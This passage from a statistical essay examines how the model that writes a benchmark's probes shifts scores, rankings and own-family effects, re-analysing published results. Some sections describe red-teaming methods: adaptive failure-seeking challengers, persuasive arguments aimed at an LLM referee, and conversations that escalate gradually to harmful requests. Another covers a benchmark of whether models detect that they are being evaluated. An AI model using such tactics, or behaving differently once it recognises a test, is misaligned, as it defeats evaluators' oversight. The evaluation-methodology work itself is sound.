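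This ablation replaces more of the designer's work than the previous one because the invented terms are new as well as the questions. But only about 60 of the 180 questions would contain an invented term. At a 6% pass rate, a target would pass three or four of them, and a few lucky answers could double its score. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel say that the results closely parallel their main ones, which is true in that both targets still did badly. The evidence better supports their caution that more work is needed to establish whether GPT-3.5's authorship helps GPT models, because the wording is familiar, or hurts them, because GPT-3.5 chose the terms most confusing to itself.

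An adaptive designer can change the level of the scores just by how it conducts the conversation. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write one set of scenarios, then had four models conduct the conversations, with Opus judging all of them. The targets were three models instructed to behave oddly and their ordinary counterparts. For one oddity, "increasing pep", the instructed and ordinary models' scores differed by about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, and by about 6 points when the other three did. Each experiment ran three times, so a single unlucky batch probably didn't cause the difference.

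Gupta and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.1 was the best of the four at bringing out the differences. This holds for conversations based on Opus's scenarios and scored by Opus, but the comparison did not test how well the other designers would do with their own scenarios.

### Whether rankings hold

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the models' rankings changed much less than their scores. With seven models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.96, and even at 0.84 most models move by no more than two places. The weaker models generally lost more points than the stronger ones, which widened the gaps between scores without changing the order much.

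Their summary that rankings transfer on four of five measures is slightly overstated, because one of the five, getting an item right in both orders, uses the same 200 items as the other four and largely repeats their information. It would be more accurate to say that rankings transferred for three of the four kinds of error.

The exception, missing qualifications, is hard to interpret. On Claude's version the seven models scored within 10 points of one another, which is about the margin of error on a single model's score with 50 items. The order of nearly tied models is fairly random, so a correlation of 0.25 may be weak evidence of a designer effect. If a second GPT-4o set, the same-designer control, reproduced the original order with a correlation of 0.9, the change of designer would be the likely cause of the low correlation. If the control's correlation were also only 0.25, the test could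 not rank these models on this kind of error.

*ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that a stable ranking can conceal an interaction, though it does not point this out. The benchmark consists of short stories in which two of the narrator's roles make competing demands. In one, a scientist finally gets a week with a rare instrument, but it is the same week as a pilgrimage that his health may never allow again. The target says which role should come first. The score measures how far its choices depart from always putting the more urgent demand first, so lower is better. A target that always does so scores 0, and random choice scores 50.

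GPT-4.1 wrote the original 13,914 stories. The researchers then made a second version with Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested four of their ten target models on it.

| Target | GPT-4.1's stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash's stories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |

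The four models rank in the same order in both versions, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. Three of them also have nearly the same scores in both. So far the results support the claim that the benchmark doesn't depend much on its designer.

But Shin and colleagues also report a "clear absence of self-preference advantage", which doesn't follow from their results. They reason that a biased benchmark would have made GPT-4.1 beat the Gemini models on the stories GPT-4.1 wrote, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on both versions. A better model can come first even on a test biased against it, so the test for self-preference should be how each model's score changes with the designer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.8 points higher on its own stories than on GPT-4.1's, and its lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 points to 7.2.

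The paper has no second set of GPT-4.1 stories for judging whether 5.8 points is a large change, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea. When the researchers reworded the question at the end of each story, GPT-4.1's score moved by up to 2.5 points and GPT-4.1 mini's by about 1.5. Three of the four changes in the table are smaller than that, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is clearly larger. This is consistent with Flash having an advantage on its own stories, though one unusual score can't establish it. The related Flash-Lite gained no more than GPT-4.1 mini.

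*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim of stability on weaker evidence. Its adaptive designer starts from questions in an existing benchmark and writes new ones, sometimes on fresh topics and sometimes as variations on an earlier question, searching more in areas where the target has failed. Each question has a reference answer, and the score is the share of questions that the target gets wrong. GPT-5.2 was the designer in the main experiment, and the researchers later tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives average error rates over the four starting benchmarks that all three designers used.

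| Designer | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 44% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 31% | 32% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 56% | 46% | 61% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the relative trends across targets remain consistent. Ministral 8B has the highest error rate with both alternative designers. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest rate when Claude is the designer and ties for the second highest when Llama is. Switching from Claude to Llama raises Gemini's rate by 25 points and Ministral's by about 6.

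The reversals are larger on individual benchmarks. On questions derived from MBPP, a set of programming tasks, Gemini's error rate was 20% when Claude designed them and 71% when Llama did. On questions derived from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, changing the designer moved GPT-5.2 from the lowest error rate of the four target models to the highest.

Some of this is noise, since each rate is based on about 100 questions. GPT-4o-mini is a target in two of the paper's experiments, and its rates on the same four benchmarks differ between them by 6, 8, 11 and 1 points. The researchers name the designer for only one of these experiments, so the two may have had different designers. The differences still suggest that a ten-point change on one benchmark means little, but Gemini's 51-point change is far larger.

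With Llama 3.3 70B as the designer, every target in the table had a higher error rate than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer and generally stronger model. This is evidence against the paper's further conclusion that the method exposes more failures with stronger designers. One possible reason for the higher error rates is that a weaker designer writes more questions with wrong reference answers. People who checked a sample of the benchmark's questions found about 94% of the reference answers correct. Comparing that figure between designers would help test this explanation.

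These results also show that trying only one alternative designer can mislead. With the original designer, GPT-5.2, Gemini's error rate was 2 points above DeepSeek's. The two were level when Llama replaced GPT-5.2, but Gemini's rate was 10 points below DeepSeek's when Claude did. A researcher who had tried only Llama might reasonably have called the comparison stable.

### Patterns and wider conclusions

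The main finding of Shin and colleagues is that language models follow urgency less well than random choice would, because they favour certain roles whatever the situation. The comparison with random choice holds with both designers, since all eight scores in the ablation lie between 66 and 81, well above the 50 of a random policy. The explanation about roles has not been tested with a second designer. The paper's figures on which roles each model favours, such as GPT-4.1's strong preference for occupations over family, come only from stories that GPT-4.1 wrote, and the ablation reports only the overall score.

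Li and colleagues tested a more surprising pattern. In their original set, the models that were good at spotting invented facts were bad at spotting missing qualifications (rank correlation −0.86). On Claude's version, the correlation between general ability and spotting missing qualifications was −0.27. They say that the pattern replicates, but this is too strong, because with only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than half the time.

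One part of the pattern has better support, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, came last on missing qualifications with both designers. On the full original set it scored 86%, while the other six scored between 92% and 95%. But even this result depends on the material. Sonnet trailed Claude Haiku 4.5 by 11 points on a hard subset of the original items, then came slightly ahead of it on a separate set of 30 hard items, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had edited both answers in each pair. The researchers also selected the two hard subsets differently, so the change of designer may not explain the reversal.

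A researcher can compare the probes themselves for changes in pattern before running any target. Gupta and colleagues did this with a test for political bias. They had Opus 4.1 write 100 single-turn scenarios, then changed the designer or its resources and classified the resulting scenarios by topic, realism and political slant. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. A target that shows bias only when a slanted question provokes it could therefore look even-handed on GPT-5's questions and partisan on Grok 4's.

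Letting the designer search the web made the questions largely neutral, and including politically charged examples in its instructions produced charged questions on both sides. Having it reason longer before writing made no meaningful difference. An ablation in which only one designer can search the web would therefore measure the effect of search as well as the effect of the model.

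## Crossing several designers with several targets

When an ablation tests every target on both designers' probes, the scores form a small table with a row for each designer and a column for each target. A *crossed design* adds more designers and again tests every target on every designer's probes. Researchers can then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the targets, how much from the designers and how much from particular pairings.

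### Splitting a score into parts

The standard model for such a table is a sum:

score = overall mean + target effect + designer effect + interaction + noise

The invented failure rates below show how to calculate each part.

| | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Designer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer A | 12% | 18% | 36% | 22% |
| Designer B | 20% | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Designer C | 28% | 44% | 42% | 38% |
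| Target's average | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The overall mean is 30%. A target's effect is its average minus the overall mean, which gives −10 points for X, 0 for Y and +10 for Z. The designer effects, calculated the same way from the rows, are −8 for A, 0 for B and +8 for C.

If nothing else mattered, Y would fail 30 + 0 + 8 = 38% of C's probes. It actually fails 44%, and the leftover 6 points are interaction, noise or both. Z would fail 48% but actually fails 42%, a leftover of −6. These leftovers make Y look slightly worse than Z on C's probes, although Y does much better than Z on A's and B's.

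Each part's share of the variation is the sum of its squared values across all cells, divided by the total for all three parts. Each target effect appears in three cells, so the targets contribute 3 × (100 + 0 + 100) = 600. The designers likewise contribute 3 × (64 + 0 + 64) = 384, and the leftovers contribute 112. The total is 1,096, so the shares are 55% for targets, 35% for designers and 10% for leftovers.

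The designers' 35% is a main effect, so it doesn't change the ranking, but the leftover 10% was enough to reverse the order of Y and Z under one designer. The shares also depend on which targets are in the table. Adding one terrible model would raise the targets' share and shrink the other shares, even if the designers' effects stayed the same.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the published results of Huang and colleagues, whose experiment had two of the designers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, write questions for the same four targets. Designers account for 48% of the variation in average error rates and targets for 42%, leaving a remainder of 10%. The choice of designer therefore affected the error rate slightly more than the choice of target.

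### Separating interaction from noise

With only one number in each cell, nobody can tell how much of a leftover is interaction and how much is noise. The invented table has nine numbers, and the overall mean, target effects, designer effects and interactions have nine free values between them (1 + 2 + 2 + 4). They therefore fit any nine numbers perfectly and leave nothing from which to estimate noise. The 6-point leftover for Y on C's probes might mean that C is good at finding Y's weaknesses, or that one batch of C's probes happened to hit them. *DEPART* (2026), which compares models' performance across languages and benchmarks, leaves the three-way interaction out of its statistical model because it has one observation per combination, so the extra term would only "re-label noise".

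Repeating the runs separates noise from interaction, because differences between runs of the same pairing can only be noise. In the invented table, the leftovers have a variance of 28, which is 112 divided by the four free values. Suppose each rate is the average of three runs. If single runs of the same pairing have a standard deviation of 6 points, noise accounts for 36 ÷ 3 = 12 of the 28. That leaves 16 for interaction, or a typical interaction of 4 points. If the standard deviation is 9 points, noise accounts for 27 of the 28, leaving little sign of interaction.

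The designer should write a new set of probes for each run, like the second set in an ablation. Reusing old probes measures only how much the target's answers and the judge's scores vary. Researchers often skip even that. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with a single output per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

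Cached responses can also hide the noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied benchmarks that use model judges and had each judge score the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies because the service that relayed the requests had saved the earlier responses, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Builders who keep the result of every probe can estimate some of the noise from a single run. With 100 independent probes and a failure rate of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. This estimate doesn't work well for adaptive tests, where one early success can change all the later probes.

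### Test materials as a sample

Psychologists faced a similar problem decades before language models. Suppose a researcher times 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. A standard test can show that the difference would probably recur with another 50 people, but not that it would recur with different nouns and verbs. A few hard-to-read verbs could have produced the whole result.

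Herbert Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised psychologists for ignoring this. They treated the words as *fixed*, as if these were the only words of interest, when they should have treated them as *random*, a sample from a larger population. In his summary of the paper, Clark called the resulting claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

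The habit persisted. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, found it throughout their field, where studies of racial attitudes, for example, use photographs of particular people to represent whole groups. They recommended mixed models, which are statistical models that can treat both the participants and the materials as samples.

Applying this idea to a language-model benchmark can change its conclusions. GSM-Symbolic took 100 school mathematics questions and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models, found that accuracy consistently dropped on the new versions, and suggested that the models had limited reasoning ability. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models. Because the 5,000 versions came from only 100 questions,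 its analysis let each question have its own difficulty and measured uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their versions. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change, even before correcting for testing so many models. The other 12 may also have got worse, but 100 questions were too few to establish it.

Probes from one designer are related, much like versions of one question. A thousand of them can give a precise failure rate for that designer's probes, but they count as only one observation for a claim about designers in general.

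Educational researchers have a method for this kind of problem, *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It treats the questions and graders of an exam as samples, and estimates how well the students' results would hold up with different ones. Anand applies it to AI systems and their judges. With designers in place of judges, and noise counted per run, the reliability of a comparison between targets is:

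target variance ÷ (target variance + interaction variance ÷ number of designers + noise variance ÷ total number of runs)

A value of 1 would mean that other designers and runs would give the same differences between targets, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.8. The formula omits the designer effect because it cancels when all targets face the same designers. A formula for the reliability of absolute levels would have to include it.

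More probes or more runs reduce only the noise term. Suppose the target effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and the interactions 5 points, so that their variances are 100 and 25. With one designer, reliability cannot exceed 100 ÷ 125 = 0.80, however many probes it writes. The limit rises to 0.89 with two designers and 0.94 with four. The margin for comparing two targets is 1.96 × √(2 × 25 ÷ number of designers). With one designer, the margin is about 14 points, and a smaller gap could easily come from the interactions. With four designers, it falls to about 7 points.

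Anand estimated the limits for judges from 350,000 real judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the limit with a single judge was 0.60 when the estimate covered nine judges. It rose to 0.80 without three judges that Anand had added to vary the panel, including one deliberately weak model and one outdated one. These figures don't measure the size of designer interactions, but they show how much such an estimate can depend on which models researchers include.

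### What two or three designers can show

Designers can reasonably be treated as fixed when the claim is only about the designers tested, as when a builder is choosing between Claude and GPT as the designer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as samples but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models. A claim that a benchmark's ranking doesn't depend on the designer is broader, because it also covers models that nobody has tried.

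Two or three designers provide very little evidence for the broader claim. In the invented table, the designers' averages are 22%, 30% and 38%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If designer effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across all designers runs from about 4 to 50 points. With seven designers and the same observed spread, it would run from about 5 to 18 points.

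A rougher calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. If designers are like random draws, the chance that the next designer's average falls outside the range of the previous averages is 2 ÷ (number of designers tried + 1). That is two-thirds after two designers, a half after three and a quarter after seven.

Researchers in other fields accept smaller samples of materials than they would ever accept of people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few would trust a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, yet many studies use about as few stimuli. Work on language models can have the same weakness. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three styles of prompting as a sample of commonly used strategies and argues that the choice of prompt contributes little variation. Three styles are too few to support that conclusion well,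 although the paper does calculate intervals for its reliability estimates.

Most capable models come from a small number of developers, so designers aren't really random draws. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. If the same is true of designers, three from one developer give less information than three from different developers.

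### Seven designers and one target

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, describes an adaptive system for finding failures. The judge's verdict on each response influences what the designer, which the paper calls a challenger, tests next. One experiment paired each of seven models as challenger with each of the same seven as judge, making 49 runs, all with Kimi K2.6 as the target. A table gives each challenger's average, lowest and highest failure rates across the seven judges.

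| Challenger | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7% | 77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.7% | 8.1% | 22.0% |

The judges' averages vary much less, from 17.3% with Claude to 28.5% with GPT. Zhang and colleagues report that challengers account for 73.9% of the variation and judges for 5.6%, with 20.5% left over. Recalculating from the 49 rates gives the same shares. Of the total of 13,305 squared percentage points, challengers account for 9,827, judges for 747 and the remainder for 2,731.

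Most of this comes from one model. Without GPT's row, the total falls by 81%, and the shares become 40.2% for challengers, 21.8% for judges and 38.0% for the remainder. Removing any other single row leaves the challengers' share between 72% and 77%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model writing the probes has more influence than the model judging the responses. This also holds among the other six challengers, but by a much smaller margin. For those six, the remainder, which reflects the pairing of challenger and judge or chance, is about as large as the challengers' share.

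GPT had the highest failure rate with all seven judges, so its lead doesn't depend on a lenient or strict judge and is no reason to discard the row. The result does show the problem with small samples of designers. The other six had averages between 13% and 26%, so a researcher who had tried only those would have had little reason to expect GPT's 58%.

The remaining 20.5% is hard to interpret because each pairing was run only once, and Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate interaction from randomness. GPT's failure rate was 27.7% with Claude as judge, about 22 points below what the averages for GPT and Claude would predict. Each GPT run had 285 cases, and if those cases were independent, chance would typically move the rate by only about 3 points. But cases in an adaptive run aren't independent, and two runs of the same pairing might diverge after an early success. The rates levelled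 off as cases accumulated within each run, but a second run might have levelled off at a different level.

The judges' verdicts also helped to steer later probes, so the judge effect combines strictness with steering. To check the scoring alone, Zhang and colleagues had six other models review the 282 cases from a run in which Kimi was challenger, target and judge. The reviewers agreed with the original pass-or-fail verdict 98.9% of the time. If judges agree as closely on GPT's probes, steering and chance, rather than strictness, would have to explain most of the difference between GPT's rate of 27.7% with Claude as judge and 77.0% with Gemini.

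These differences matter for CART's main results, which compare seven targets using Claude as the challenger and Gemini as the judge. In the 49-run experiment, Kimi's failure rate with that pairing was 9.7%. With GPT as the challenger and the same judge, the rate was nearly eight times as high, so the level of the scores depends heavily on the challenger.

This experiment can't show whether the ranking of targets also depends on the challenger, because Kimi was the only target. GPT's probes might raise every target's failure rate by a similar amount, or they might be especially effective against Kimi. A single target suited Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which was to study challengers and judges. But testing seven challengers on seven targets with a single judge would also have taken 49 runs, and would have given direct evidence about the ranking.

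### Six transcript authors and six readers

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) crossed the models it measured with the models that produced the test material. Each measured model reads a transcript of an AI conversation, then answers questions about whether it came from an evaluation or from ordinary deployment. The paper calls these models judges, but they correspond to the targets of a behavioural benchmark because the benchmark measures their ability to tell the two apart.

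The crossed experiment used transcripts of real deployment, mainly people's sessions with coding agents. Six models had produced the assistant's side of the transcripts, and six models read them, with about 50 samples for each pairing. Each score was the average answer to two questions, where 0 means real use and 1 means a test. The experiment varied which model wrote the assistant's side, but the probes, which were the questions put to the readers, stayed the same. Its figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much probe-writers matter.

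| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Reader | 27.08% |
| Transcript author | 11.25% |
| Interaction | 3.21% |
| Remainder | 58.47% |

Each pairing has many scores, so the remainder estimates the noise, which the CART table could not do. With roughly 1,800 scores, noise alone would produce an interaction share of about 0.8%. The observed share is 3.21%, so some interaction is probably real, but it is much smaller than the author's main effect. All six readers found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use, and these scored 0.155 lower on average than the others.

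Clark's criticism may apply to the significance test, which treats all 1,800 scores as independent. If all six readers saw the same transcripts, there were only about 300 independent transcripts. The F statistic for authors, which compares the variation between authors with the noise, is 67.2. In the worst case, where all the remaining variation comes from differences between transcripts, it would fall to about 11, which is still far too high to be due to chance.

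An author effect could also come from the users, since people may bring different tasks to different coding agents. To test this, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message, followed by either the original model's reply or one the reader wrote itself. Replacing the original reply reduced the author's share of variation from 2.8% to 1.0%, and they conclude that the models' style was the main cause. The tasks seem to have mattered too, because the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank only from 0.147 to 0.096. The order also changed, as Opus 4.5's conversations had looked the most like real use, but its users' requests looked the most like tests without its replies.

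The choice of authors also affected the readers' ranking. The benchmark ranks readers by AUROC, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues compared the ranking on transcripts from a mixture of authors with the ranking on transcripts from each reader's own model family, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.83. With six readers, a correlation of 0.83 could mean that one moved two places and two others moved one place each. Some of the movement may be chance, because several readers had similar scores. On the mixture, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88.

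The paper treats the own-family ranking as the unconfounded one, and designs a statistical correction to bring the other ranking closer to it. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how well each model would recognise its own real use. It is less convincing as a comparison of ability, because the readers take different tests. Claude models read Claude transcripts, which every reader found the most like real use, so they may have had an easier task. Even the mixture differed between readers, since it left out anything the reader had written.

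A designer effect leaves the ranking of targets unchanged only if every target faces the same designers in the same proportions. In the invented table at the start, target X fails less often than target Y on every designer's probes. But if a builder tested X only on designer C's probes and Y only on designer A's, X would fail 28% of the time and Y 18%, and Y would look safer.

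## Testing whether a designer favours or penalises its own family

A model-written benchmark may raise or lower the scores of models from the designer's own developer. This *own-family effect* is a designer-target interaction, and the simplest ways of measuring it can show an effect where there is none or miss one that exists.

### Why the effect could run either way

Models from the same developer usually share training data and methods. When the designer and target come from the same family, the topics and phrasing of the prompts may therefore resemble the target's training data, which makes the questions easier for it to interpret. In a safety test, the target may also have been trained to refuse very similar requests.

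The same overlap can lower the target's score. A designer asked for persuasive arguments will tend to write ones that sound plausible to it, and these may also sound plausible to related models. Keeping only the probes that one model failed adds to this effect. Phang and colleagues found that such filtering also lowers the scores of models built on the same base.

Mistakes that the designer shares with a related model can raise or lower that model's score, depending on who writes the answer key. Suppose both models give the same wrong date for a battle. If the designer writes the key, the related model gets credit for the wrong date, but if a historian writes it, the related model loses a point that an unrelated model might have earned.

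### Two measures that mix in something else

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon et al., 2026) describes ATAD, a system in which models write, check and solve questions about anomalies in text, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest of its paragraph. For each designer, ATAD's Bias Index is the average accuracy of the designer's own family on the designer's questions, minus the average accuracy of all other models on those questions. *BenchBench* instead calculates a family gap for each target model, which is the target's average accuracy on questions by designers from its own family, minus its average accuracy on questions by other designers.

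The Bias Index includes any difference in general ability between the families, and the family gap includes any difference in difficulty between the designers' questions. The invented failure rates below show how each measure can mislead. Target A and designer A come from one developer, and target B and designer B come from another.

| | Designer A | Designer B | Family gap of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
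| Target A | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| Target B | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Target A minus target B | +10 points | +10 points | |

These are failure rates, so a positive number means that a family does worse on its own probes. The Bias Index for family A is 50 − 40 = +10 points, and its family gap is 50 − 30 = +20 points. These positive values arise because A is the weaker model and designer A's probes are harder, although they suggest that designer A is hard on its own family. Target A also fails 10 points more often than target B on designer B's probes, and target B also fails 20 points more often on designer A's probes than on designer B's.

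*BenchBench* reports measurable family gaps that are "typically modest in aggregate" and not positive for every family. Its panel's average accuracy was about 5 points lower on the hardest designer's questions than on the easiest designer's, so a gap of a few points in either direction could come from differences in difficulty alone.

### Correcting for ability and difficulty together

The interaction removes both. It compares target A's extra failures on designer A's probes with target B's extra failures on the same probes:

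(50 − 30) − (40 − 20) = 50 − 30 − 40 + 20 = 0

There is no own-family effect here. If target A had failed 56% of designer A's probes, the interaction would be +6 points.

With only two families, a researcher can't tell which family those 6 points come from. Designer A may write probes that are unusually hard for target A, or designer B may write probes that are unusually hard for target B, and either would produce the same sum. With a third family, the researcher can estimate every target's ability and every designer's difficulty using only pairings of different families. Those estimates predict each target's score on its own family's probes, and the difference between the actual and predicted scores is the own-family effect.

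ATAD's results show how much the correction matters. Four models, one from each family, wrote 700 questions each, and twelve target models answered every question. Yoa and colleagues report index values close to zero and conclude that no family has an advantage on its own questions, but applying their formula to the accuracies in the paper gives very different values. In the table, a family's lead is its average accuracy minus the average for all other models.

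| Family | Published index | Lead on its own designer's questions | Average lead on other designers' questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.53 | +13.9 | +7.5 | +6.4 |
| Gemini | −0.24 | −4.8 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Claude | +2.00 | −9.1 | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| LLaMA | −0.57 | +4.3 | −3.0 | +7.3 |

The second column of numbers is the index as defined. About half of GPT-4o's strong apparent bias towards GPT models on this index reflects those models' ability, since they also lead by 7.5 points on other designers' questions. Likewise, most of Claude's 9.1-point deficit also appears on other designers' questions. The last column corrects for both ability and difficulty, and suggests a moderate advantage for two families and a small disadvantage for the other two.

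Even the corrected figures depend heavily on a few target models. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored far below chance on some of the multiple-choice tasks, which suggests a problem with the answer format. Without those two targets, GPT's advantage falls from 6.4 points to 3.0. LLaMA's advantage comes entirely from the small LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has a corrected effect of +16.8 points. For LLaMA 3.3 70B, which wrote the questions, the effect is −2.3.

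Yoa and colleagues also point out that no model got the top score on questions written by a designer from its own family. This is weak evidence against favouritism, as is the similar argument by Shin and colleagues.

### When some designers' probes are much harder

Subtraction works less well when some designers write much harder prompts than others. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case. Call of Cthulhu is a horror role-playing game in which players describe their actions in words and a referee decides which ones need a dice roll. The target models played the referee and failed if they let a risky action succeed without a roll.

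GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 384 risky scenarios. For every scenario, they wrote one neutral description of the player's action and three persuasive ones, which claimed expertise, gave a bogus scientific argument or played down the risk. In one example, a player about to leap between wet rooftops argues that the rainwater will propel him twice as far. The designers also wrote some routine scenarios that needed no roll, but the target models almost never got these wrong.

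Across 22 targets, the failure rate was 17.00% on Gemini's probes and 2.11% on GPT's, a gap so large that a raw comparison of own-family and other probes cannot show whether a designer favours or penalises its own family. GPT models failed 3.53% of the time on GPT's probes and 19.30% on the rest, which makes them look well defended against their own family. Gemini models failed 14.89% of the time on Gemini's probes and 3.50% on the rest, which makes them look especially vulnerable to theirs.

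Chen and colleagues correct for this by dividing each family's failure rate on its own probes by the rate expected from the family's general robustness and the designer's general strength. The GPT ratio can be closely reproduced from their published figures. GPT models failed 14.04% of all three designers' probes, about 1.5 times the 9.26% average for all targets. GPT's probes had a failure rate of 2.11%, so GPT models should fail about 1.5 × 2.11 = 3.2% of them. They failed 3.53%, about 1.1 times the expected rate. The published ratios are 1.11 for GPT, 1.11 for Gemini and 0.88 for Claude, and Chen and colleagues see no evidence of a systematic own-family effect.

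Using a ratio instead of the previous section's additive model changes the conclusion. The additive model predicts a GPT failure rate of 14.04 + 2.11 − 9.26 = 6.9%. The actual rate is 3.4 points lower, which would suggest that GPT models have an advantage on their own family's probes, whereas the ratio suggests a slight disadvantage. The ratio is more sensible here because families can't differ by as many percentage points on probes that rarely cause failures as they do on hard ones. The additive model therefore predicts too many failures for a weak family.

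The ratio of 1.11 also reflects a small number of extra failures. The five GPT targets failed roughly 270 times, where about 245 failures were expected. Each scenario produces 20 verdicts from those targets (four descriptions, five models), so two unlucky scenarios could account for the whole excess.

Each designer invented its own scenarios, so the neutral descriptions serve as a control for scenario difficulty. Without any persuasion, targets still failed 6.71% of the time on Gemini's scenarios and 0.34% on GPT's. Part of the higher failure rate on Gemini's scenarios therefore comes from the situations it chose, or from scenarios where the need for a roll was less clear. Excluding the neutral cases from the overall averages gives failure rates of about 20.4% for Gemini's persuasive descriptions and 2.7% for GPT's. Persuasion added nearly 14 points to the rate on Gemini's scenarios and only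 about 2 to the rate on GPT's, but it multiplied Gemini's rate by about three and GPT's by about eight. To find out which designer is more persuasive, Chen and colleagues would need all three to write persuasive descriptions for the same scenarios.

The experiment gives some evidence that a familiar style doesn't strongly affect the targets. Claude's bogus scientific arguments were about twice as long as the other designers' and full of words like "biomechanically". If familiarity had a strong effect, Claude models should have stood out on these probes, but they failed only slightly less often than expected.

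### When a target scores near the top of the scale

A ceiling can distort the correction in a similar way. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical ethics in Japanese, in conversations that moved gradually from a harmless question to a harmful one. In one, the user asks about the history of unpaid hospital bills, then asks for help with a screenplay, and finally requests a manual for turning away uninsured foreign patients. Two other models scored each reply from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest.

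Models from the Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families wrote the conversations. To look for own-family effects, Liu and colleagues used the three of these families that were also in the main evaluation. For each, they drew 300 conversations by the family's own designer and 300 by other designers. They subtracted each target's average score to remove differences in general safety, and each question's average score to remove differences in difficulty, then compared what was left.

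| Family | Own-family minus other-family score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | −1.11 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | −0.09 | 0.20 |

Claude models thus did worse on the conversations Claude wrote than their general safety and the conversations' difficulty would predict. Liu and colleagues conclude that no family benefits from familiarity, and that the ranking, which Claude tops, if anything underestimates Claude.

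The scale may partly explain the Claude result. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 9.36 and Claude Sonnet 4 9.06, so they had little room to score higher on easy conversations. Suppose a Claude model scores 9 on every conversation, while the other targets average 5 on most conversations and 7 on Claude's. The Claude model's lead then falls from 4 points to 2 on its own family's conversations. The correction would produce a 2-point penalty, even though the model behaved the same on both sets.

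This would require Claude's conversations to be milder than the others. They may have been, because the pipeline dropped conversations that a designer refused to write, and a cautious designer would lose its most harmful ones. The average score of the other targets on each designer's conversations would show whether Claude's were milder. If they were instead harder than the rest, the ceiling would be making a real penalty look smaller than it is.

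The benchmark also filtered its questions in a way that could favour certain families. Before anyone wrote the conversations, five models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families answered 3,350 harmful questions, and Liu and colleagues kept the 1,935 that at least two of the five refused. This could make other models from those families look safer, the opposite effect of selecting probes that a model failed.

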